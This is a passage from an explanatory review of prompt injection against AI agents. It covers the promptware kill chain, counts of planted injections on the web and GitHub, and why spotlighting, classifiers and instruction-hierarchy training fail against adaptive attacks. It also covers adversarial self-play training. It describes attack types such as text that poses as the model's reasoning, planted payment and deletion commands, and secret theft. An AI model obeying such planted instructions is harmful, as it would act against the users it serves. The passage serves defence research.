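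Putting agents in separate teams restores a boundary between them, but the system also lacked one between people. Both agents had the administrator's rights, so the second agent added tools but no further rights. The escalation happened when text from a user who could not open the restricted ticket began to steer agents that could. A stricter system could limit an agent's rights to those of the least privileged person whose text it has read. This would have prevented the copying, but an office assistant would lose access to almost everything after opening one email from a stranger.

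A less drastic control is to treat a message between agents like any other action. Ji and colleagues include such messages in their definition of privilege escalation, so a request to another agent, like a tool call, must be part of the user's task. Software can then trace the second agent's call back to the ticket that prompted it, instead of treating the first agent's request as the administrator's own.

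### The promptware kill chain

Many of these attacks have several steps, and Brodt and colleagues argue that they have therefore come to resemble malware. They use the word "promptware" for inputs that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious activity. They divide such an attack into seven stages, adapting the cyber kill chain that Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe network intrusions. The last column of the table shows how many of the paper's 36 cases, from February 2023 to January 2026, include each stage.

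| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injection makes the model look for data and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains in storage and takes effect again later | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
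| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves a goal, such as stealing data or running code | 36 |

An attack may skip some stages, and stages can overlap. Brodt and colleagues describe the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Reconnaissance comes after initial access because the model does it from inside the application, whereas in a conventional intrusion the attacker studies the target first. Command and control depends on persistence and on the agent's ability to fetch text from the internet.

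This scheme uses "privilege escalation" in an unusual sense, to mean jailbreaking the model rather than gaining access rights. Brodt and colleagues reason that a model has no user accounts, so its privileges are the things it could do but normally refuses to do. By this definition, the ServiceNow attack may have involved no privilege escalation, since reading and updating tickets was the agents' ordinary work. Yet the attack let a user with almost no rights use an administrator's rights, and no stage of the chain specifically describes that step. The paper does allow for attacks that need no jailbreak because the model would carry out the requested action anyway.

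According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the 36 cases went through four or more stages. The introduction gives at least 15, which matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone, and the full list of cases gives 22. No case went through more than five. Four stages is not hard to reach, because every case includes the first and last stages and nearly every case also counts as privilege escalation, so most attacks need just one more. An injection sent by email can add that stage by staying in the mailbox until the agent retrieves it, which Brodt and colleagues count as persistence. Without that kind of persistence, five of the 22 cases would drop to three stages.

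The share of cases with at least four stages rose from 0 of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Some increase is expected, because an attack cannot persist in an agent's memory until the agent has one. But the researchers selected prominent studies and incidents, so the trend may also reflect growing interest in elaborate demonstrations.

The comparison with malware is useful because it draws attention to what happens after an injection succeeds. Brodt and colleagues reviewed countermeasures and found much more work on the first two stages than on the later ones. They list three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. An application without memory, links to other agents or powerful tools is less risky even if its model is easy to deceive. A developer who thinks only about filtering injections may overlook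 this.

The analogy is less useful for detecting attacks. Defenders can reasonably expect several chances to notice an intruder when a kill chain takes weeks, but an agent can read a hostile ticket and leak a secret within a single run, and 14 of the 36 cases had only two or three stages. Injections are also harder to recognise than copies of a known malicious file, which antivirus programs can detect, because an attacker can reword an injection without changing its purpose.

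Conventional malware often brings its own code, which a computer can refuse to run. The ServiceNow attack ran only the customer's own agents and tools, which used valid rights. Hardy's account of the confused deputy fits that attack better than the comparison with malware does, and it is more helpful to a developer deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. The kill chain is more helpful after an attack has succeeded, when someone has to find out whether the agent saved the injected text to memory or passed it to another agent.

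## Are such attacks happening outside the laboratory?

People plant instructions for AI agents on public web pages and in code repositories, and researchers have counted thousands of examples. Most are pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. Confirmed cases of harm are much harder to find.

Most of what the public knows about the damage an injection can do comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product or model themselves. There are dozens of these, including many of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, and new ones appear often. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale that nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, and hostile text on a live page shows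 that somebody has tried one or wanted to look as if they had. Only a victim's loss shows that a stranger's attack succeeded against an agent in ordinary use.

### Counts from the open web

Four measurements came out in spring 2026. Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and described the scan on its security blog. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of one monthly snapshot of the same archive. Two security companies published collections of cases. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, and Sewani wrote *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* for Forcepoint X-Labs.

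| Publisher | Material scanned | How it recognised an injection | Injections found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Google | Several monthly snapshots, each of 2–3 billion pages | Stock phrases, then a Gemini model, then human review | No count published |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected servers | 3,963 stock phrases, then largely manual review | 15,387 |
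| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data, with no total | Detections by the company's systems | 12 cases described in detail |
| Sewani | Public websites, with no total | Four stock phrases, then analysis of each case | 10 |

Adding these numbers together would count some injections twice, because one site, which tells agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, is in both companies' collections. Repetition also inflates the largest count, since a single site supplied 1,262 of the 15,387 injections. In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, but those pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

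Searching for stock phrases also brings up a lot of harmless text, because security articles quote phrases that attackers use. Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of theirs as prompt injections.

### Who writes the text, and why

In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues traced 81% of the prompt injections to the website's operator and less than 2% to comments or posts by users. Many operators want to stop AI companies from collecting their pages, or at least to find out when a visitor is a machine.

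A text could have more than one aim. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, 3,100 to expose AI visitors, and 1,500 to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 were meant to steal data. They appeared on ten pages, or at most one page in 120 million, so an agent opening 1,000 random pages a day would find one at most about once every 330 years. But agents do not open pages at random, and an attacker will put the text where a chosen victim's agent is likely to read it. A web archive also contains no private email, calendars or shared documents.

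Google found a similar mixture. Besides pranks and advertising, it saw site owners giving AI systems helpful context for their summaries. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but judged them unsophisticated.

The cases collected by companies look more alarming. Four of Unit 42's 12 cases are attempts to spend the user's money: a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and the $5,000 payment. Unit 42 rated eight of the 12 as high or critical in severity, but it based the ratings on what the attacker intended, not on the chance of success. One "critical" case is a single hidden line telling any AI that reads it to delete its database. Google examined similar simple deletion commands and thought they were unlikely to work.

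Sewani concludes that attackers are using injection as a weapon, though several of the ten examples read like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labeled "AI funnies". A page with a request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the item contestants hunt for in hacking competitions, so it may be a puzzle.

Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell protection against the pages they list, and both articles advertise it. The examples therefore deserve more weight than the companies' labels for them, because a company selling protection gains from calling a prank an attack. The advertising is no reason to doubt that the pages exist.

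Google also repeated its scan on different snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because a rise from 25 pages to 33 would be the same percentage as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000.

### Attacks on coding agents

GitHub, the largest host of public code, is a better place to look for serious attacks because strangers can write text there that a project's agents will read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. It also checked the introductory files of more than two million projects.

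The study looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. It did not rely on stock phrases because matching them in an early trial, on one month of GitHub text, had produced 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these down, a program removed text copied from projects' standard forms, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually.

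This left 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the texts were notes that projects had written for their own agents, for example to say that one agent was already working on a problem. The rest set the tone or format of an agent's writing, or kept agents away from parts of the work. The introductory files of four more projects also contained attacks.

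The 43 attacks were rare, but they were more purposeful than most prompt injections found on the web. Nineteen tried to steal passwords, keys or other secrets from the agent, and 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task. Eleven of those 16 came from one account and tried to get visiting agents to follow that account and give its projects stars, GitHub's mark of approval. Nineteen of the 43 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

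Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The replay does not show whether any of the 43 worked on the agent it targeted, since that agent may have used a different model or had fewer permissions.

Both authors work at Radware, another security company, so they deserve credit for reporting how few attacks they found. But their census misses attacks written in plain view, and they left out payloads that owners had planted to test their own systems. Hidden text for AI systems more than doubled over the four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. Much of it was projects' notes to their own agents, however, so the increase doesn't show how fast attacks are growing.

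### Rising detections and criminal tools

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports the steepest rise. The security company's products check the text that customers send to language models. Between March and May 2026, the median detection rate for long malicious inputs rose roughly fivefold, to nearly 1% of everything observed, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same.

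Check Point connects the rise to indirect injection because long inputs often include web pages, documents and the output of other tools. This is plausible, but the rise could have other causes. Check Point also reports that the inputs agents process have been growing because they contain more outside material. If long inputs make up more of the traffic, a larger share of detections will come from them even if attackers have changed nothing. Detectors also have more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer text.

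When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. In the GitHub study, human reviewers checked 1,019 items that the second language model had labelled as attacks, and agreed with the label in only 32 cases. Check Point's detector may be much more accurate, but a detection rate of 1% still does not show that the attack rate is 1%.

The full report says that indirect injection has moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use". Check Point Research's shorter July summary says only that the pattern suggests indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. The full report's claim is based partly on the 15,387 web injections and Forcepoint's ten cases, so it does not independently confirm either set of findings.

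Criminals appear to be interested in indirect prompt injection. In late May, a bulletin from Check Point Research (2026) noted that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that use it. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. Their work on these tools suggests that they expect to profit from such attacks, but it does not establish that anyone has lost money to them yet.

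Criminal forums already sell a related product, ready-made jailbreaks for coding agents. Check Point Research describes these as instruction files that an agent loads at the start of every session. Buyers install them in their own agents to get help with hacking. An attacker who broke into several Mexican government agencies used such a file. The agencies suffered real harm, but the attack relied on jailbreaking the attacker's own agent rather than on injecting prompts into one the agencies used.

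### Confirmed losses

None of these measurements identifies a victim who lost money or data because an agent obeyed a planted instruction. Unit 42's closest case is a scam advertisement from December 2025, whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad checker.

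The most recent incident involves Alibaba Cloud. In December 2026, the company said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts had been part of its measures against abuse. Many website owners use injections to detect bots, but asking for sensitive data from the user's side goes well beyond that. Alibaba Cloud's acknowledgement is stronger evidence than an anonymous line on a web page, but it is still only evidence of an attempt, since an agent may ignore such a prompt.

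Other reports describe AI-related attacks that are easy to mistake for prompt injection. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency CERT-In warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures, causing unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). The warning does not show that anyone took over the firms' own agents. Check Point Research describes GlassWorm, malware that spread through packages for connecting AI agents to tools, in more than 150 repositories. Such malware can do damage without influencing a model's behaviour.

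The lack of confirmed losses could mean that attacks rarely succeed. It could also mean that victims rarely notice them, because an injected agent's actions appear in the records as the victim's own, or that companies that work out what happened prefer not to publish it.

For the crude injections common on the web, a low success rate is probably a large part of the explanation. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials did not test carefully targeted attacks on agents with tools, where undetected successes seem more likely.

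### Reused text or automated search?

Nearly all the injections found so far look like simple text that someone wrote by hand or copied. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, and that 99% of those injections directly instructed the model to drop its current task. In Unit 42's data, 85% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards were social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or a security update. Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, including kinds that researchers had published in 2025.

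Sewani takes the shared wording as a sign of organised tools, but copying seems a simpler explanation, because many articles and jokes repeat the same few phrases.

Most of these studies found injections by searching for well-known phrases, so they could have missed attacks produced by automated search, which need not contain any of those phrases. Such an attack might instead present the unwanted action as part of the user's task. The GitHub study is more informative because its first step did not depend on wording. Even in that study, only nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields. The attackers behind those nine had evidently read the project's published workflow, but a person can do that without a search program.

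Simple measures still stop many of these attacks. When Nakibly and Babo removed hidden comments before the models read the text, none of the 43 attacks worked. Attackers can respond by writing in plain view, so this result is a better guide to the attacks of 2026 than to later ones. The examples in these collections are easy to catch, and a filter that catches all of them may still do far worse against an automated search like the one by Kurakin and colleagues.

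Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers are automating their work. Tailored attacks will probably reach some agents well before others. A well-known software project that publishes its workflow and gives its agent secret keys should prepare for them now. Someone whose assistant only summarises news articles has less to fear and will mostly encounter pranks.

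## Can filters, prompts and training stop injection?

Removing hidden comments stops only the attacks written in those comments. To try to stop hostile instructions wherever they appear, developers mark untrusted text in the prompt, screen it with a second model, or train the agent's own model to give it less authority. All three defences rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text, and none limits what the agent can do when that model fails.

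### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the system message telling the model not to obey instructions in a document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that such a warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They proposed changing the untrusted text itself, so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of its input. They tested three ways of doing this, each with an explanation in the system message:

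- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words.
- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read.

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. Delimiting cut that rate by about half. In a summarising task, datamarking lowered it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores much worse because the model made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4 handled encoding well. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters, since an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can add them to the hostile text.

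They attributed the results to the marks telling the model where each piece of text came from. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version on Google's Gemini and found that the marks worked mainly by breaking the attacker's key phrases into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. If that is generally true, spotlighting disrupts familiar wording but does little to teach the model which text has authority.

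A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or as an attack. Developers usually train a small language model on both ordinary text and known injections. If the classifier flags a tool result, the surrounding software withholds that result from the agent. Developers can easily add a classifier to an existing product, and they don't need access to the agent's weights.

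Text flagged by a filter often contains something the user needs. If an attacker adds a line to an invoice, discarding the invoice stops both the attack and the payment. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with the small model Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. Against one published attack, the classifier PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46% to 0.2%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16% of cases, compared with 32% without a defence. Against another, PromptGuard helped much less, and 31% of attempts still succeeded.

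A classifier also has to judge ordinary-looking instructions without knowing whether their author had the right to give them.

Two other defences test what a text does to a model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same text, with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the text, not the user. Both methods work best if the attacker does not know about the test.

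### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models follow injected instructions because they give every instruction the same priority. It compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. The paper proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, and tool results last.

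The model should still follow lower-level instructions that are consistent with higher-level ones, which Wallace and colleagues call aligned. If the developer has set up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user tells the assistant to sell a car for a dollar, the instruction is misaligned, and the model should ignore it or, if it cannot proceed, refuse.

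They generated training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the instruction. To produce injections for web search results, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write text that misled the first.

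The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at protecting its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although its training included no jailbreak examples. It also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this.

One approach treats every instruction in web pages and other tool results as misaligned. This is safe when the user wants a basketball score, but it doesn't work for tasks like AgentDyn's, which depend on third-party instructions. Researchers have also tried ranking instructions more finely. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises the model more for serious violations than for slight ones.

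A trained hierarchy is only as reliable as the labels on the text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software gives a text a privileged label, the model's training makes that text more influential. In the Gemini CLI case, the automation copied strangers' text into the agent's prompt, so a model that ranked its sources perfectly would still have given that text too much weight. Even correct labels can fail, because Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label.

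### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work from among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

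The tests on agents used 80 cases from AgentDojo. The search could try up to 800 texts per case, and a case counted as a success if any of them worked. The table compares this search with a single static attack from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
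| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the success rate of attacks against the two prompt-based defences as rising from as low as 1% for static attacks to more than 95% for adaptive ones. The 1% is for spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither defence did well even against the static attack. Spotlighting also barely slowed the search on Gemini, where the median successful search took 14 attempts with it and 13 without. GPT-5 Mini held up better, and spotlighting seems to have helped it, though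 an attacker would still have succeeded in almost half the cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would have raised that figure.

PIGuard was the most resistant classifier, but it nearly halved Gemini's utility. MELON was easier to bypass when the attacker knew how it worked. On Llama 3.3, the search bypassed it in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% when the attacker had read the paper describing it.

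Training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case the researchers tried.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only one task tested spotlighting, and in it people's attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it on four of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of attempts succeeded with spotlighting and 29% without it. A single task cannot show that spotlighting makes an agent weaker, but the defence clearly gave these models little protection from people who could keep trying.

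### Why fixed tests misled their authors

An agent with no defence can get a perfect score on a static test. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. Someone who tested a new filter on GPT-5 Mini with only the static attack would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the filter.

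A large number of test cases can also give a false impression of variety. Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, but all of them contained versions of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. Their results show that datamarking stops that attack on the models they tested. The results provide little evidence about text that presents the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's own task, as many of the successful attacks in the later study did. Repeating the user's request does not help against such text, because the text appears to serve that request.

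Many developers also build a defence using known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most uses of machine learning, this would only make the results somewhat optimistic. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's spam still catches much of this year's. But someone attacking a particular agent can keep searching until they find a text unlike anything in the training data. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 kinds of attack has an excellent average score, but it still fails against an attacker who finds the remaining kind.

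Some researchers had gone further and run automated attacks, but they often reused a general method from an earlier paper without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image recognition a decade earlier, when researchers had already learned to design each attack around the defence.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences that first looked effective later proved much less robust on varied data and attacks. Fixed tests are still useful for checking that a new model has not become worse, but they soon stop distinguishing between models. In an August 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report, four models scored between 99.8% and 100% on known injections in connected services.

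### Training an attacker and defenders together

Work on image classifiers suggested a better way to train models against attacks. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of manipulated images soon failed against new ones. They became robust only when the training program kept searching for new attacks on them throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

OpenAI applied this idea to agents on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents train against each other. Each round went as follows:

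1. The training software chose a task, one of several defending models, a goal for the attacker, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafted a text, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised it, then submitted a final version.
3. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red then received no reward.
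4. The defender carried on with its task with the submitted text in place.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender did what the attacker wanted. The defender earned one for resisting and completing its original task.
6. The software updated both models and began again.

Using several defenders was important because the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one. Defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to search for each one's vulnerabilities.

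GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In a copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026). GPT-5.1 had been through instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank instructions by source, but it was still vulnerable to an extensive automated search.

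OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Several tests measured the effect:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios, which training had left out | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain withheld from training | The model withstood between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one scoring error |
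| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |

The second row shows the hardest test and the best indication of how far the training carries over to new attacks. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each area of use and left out coding agents. In the worst of these tests, the model failed nearly half the time, although errors in labels and scoring account for some of the failures.

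The under-4% result is impressive for a model running without outside filters. However, GPT-Red wrote both the test attacks and the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so the training resembled the test, as it later did with Astra. The 0.05% figure is narrower still, because it covers only text that arrives as a chat message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content.

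Self-play uncovered at least one kind of attack that OpenAI had not known about, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 95.9%. OpenAI also says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

Results from later models suggest that the improvement has continued. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of its predecessor. Astra's better results on the Gray Swan benchmark and the simulated message board support this. But Sol did much worse on these two tests than the under-4% result would suggest. On the message board, attacks succeeded against Sol in about half of all runs, although OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks.

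### When a bigger collection of attacks is worse

Generating more attacks does not necessarily produce a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment by He and colleagues in which the larger of two collections of attacks usually produced the weaker agent.

They ran two reinforcement-learning attack programs against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. One was RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues. The other was PISmith, a newer program that Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed to test defences more thoroughly. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% and collected 4,282.

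He and colleagues then trained copies of the model and of Llama-3.1-8B on each collection. The two training methods were reinforcement learning and supervised training, in which a model learns to copy correct actions. They tested the trained copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that the models had not seen. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
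|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller one. With 40 cases, the difference in the first row is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other rows differ by only one or two. According to Zorz, the researchers had chosen cases in which simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that training on more attacks always helps, but it is weak evidence that it does harm.

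The proposed explanation is that many of the attacks were essentially duplicates. Wen and colleagues had already noticed that RL-Hammer tends to reword a single pattern, and PISmith seems to have the same weakness. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick, such as a claim that the user's task is already finished, may learn to resist that trick and little else.

To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then grouped the descriptions into basic strategies. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained unseen attacks. If the programs had kept finding new strategies, the score should have kept rising. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, it levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early on. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that lack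 of variety is the only cause.

Their remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for new strategies:

r_cov = a × (1 − ES)

The factor a is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and ES measures how well existing strategies explain the attack. A working attack that only rewords an old one gets almost no extra reward. Without a, the program could get the reward by writing nonsense.

PIPETTE collected even more attacks than PISmith on both models, and agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the most robust in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the worst-case rate fell to 20.0%. So a large collection is not a problem if it covers enough strategies. OpenAI's use of many defenders also encourages variety, because it makes it harder for a single strategy to keep winning.

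He and colleagues also changed how the defender learns. A common reward for a defending agent is

r_def = u × (1 − a)

where u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and a is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that abandons the task earns zero, exactly like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward gives no hint of which mistake it made. Ordinary training can therefore damage an agent's usefulness. In one of the supervised runs, Llama's share of completed tasks fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE has the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and gives it separate feedback on each token it writes. Llama then completed 41% of its tasks, and Qwen3-4B rose slightly from 62% to 65%.

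With both changes in place, adaptive attacks of about 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 10% of cases on the three models tested this way. On Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate of the stronger attack fell from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% under an earlier training method. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, though, and Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacker model can make an apparently robust target look much weaker.

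### Can training keep pace with attackers?

OpenAI argues that adversarial training creates a cycle in which a more robust model forces the next attacker to become stronger, and that attacker supplies better training data for the next model. OpenAI also has an advantage over most attackers because it can inspect the model's output probabilities, run as many tests as its computing power allows without risking a ban, and fix weaknesses before release. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

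Some evidence that training works also comes from outside the company. Willison, who has long been sceptical of such defences, concluded that the big developers' training appears to make these attacks much harder. He described an experiment in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded.

The opposing argument is that attacks are becoming harder, but that this can never amount to a guarantee. A test can only show that particular attackers failed. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If 6,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to attempts like those 6,000, not to a better attacker or a new strategy, and nobody can list all the texts that an attacker might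 write.

Timing also favours the attacker, because a developer has to finish training before release, while attackers can study the finished model for as long as people use it. PIPETTE, for example, searches for attacks on the original model and then trains a new model. He et al. acknowledge that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that exist only in the trained version. More rounds would help, but developers would always have to release the last version without another round of training.

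These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how often attacks succeed and the second concerns whether a developer can rule them out. The record since 2024 supports the first position for the best-funded developers. Whether they stay ahead probably depends on whether attackers gain access to equally strong models. Their lead is not secure, since Kurakin and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios. Small developers using open-weight models have less reason for confidence. The second position is right that developers cannot rule attacks out, and OpenAI does not dispute this. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and the company plans to keep using human testers, monitoring and other safeguards alongside training.

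The missing guarantee matters more when an agent can do more harm. If one hostile email in 10,000 makes an assistant write a misleading summary, most users would accept the risk. The same rate would be intolerable for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, since an attacker can easily send 10,000 emails and needs only one to work. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

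## Why treat a model's output as untrusted input?

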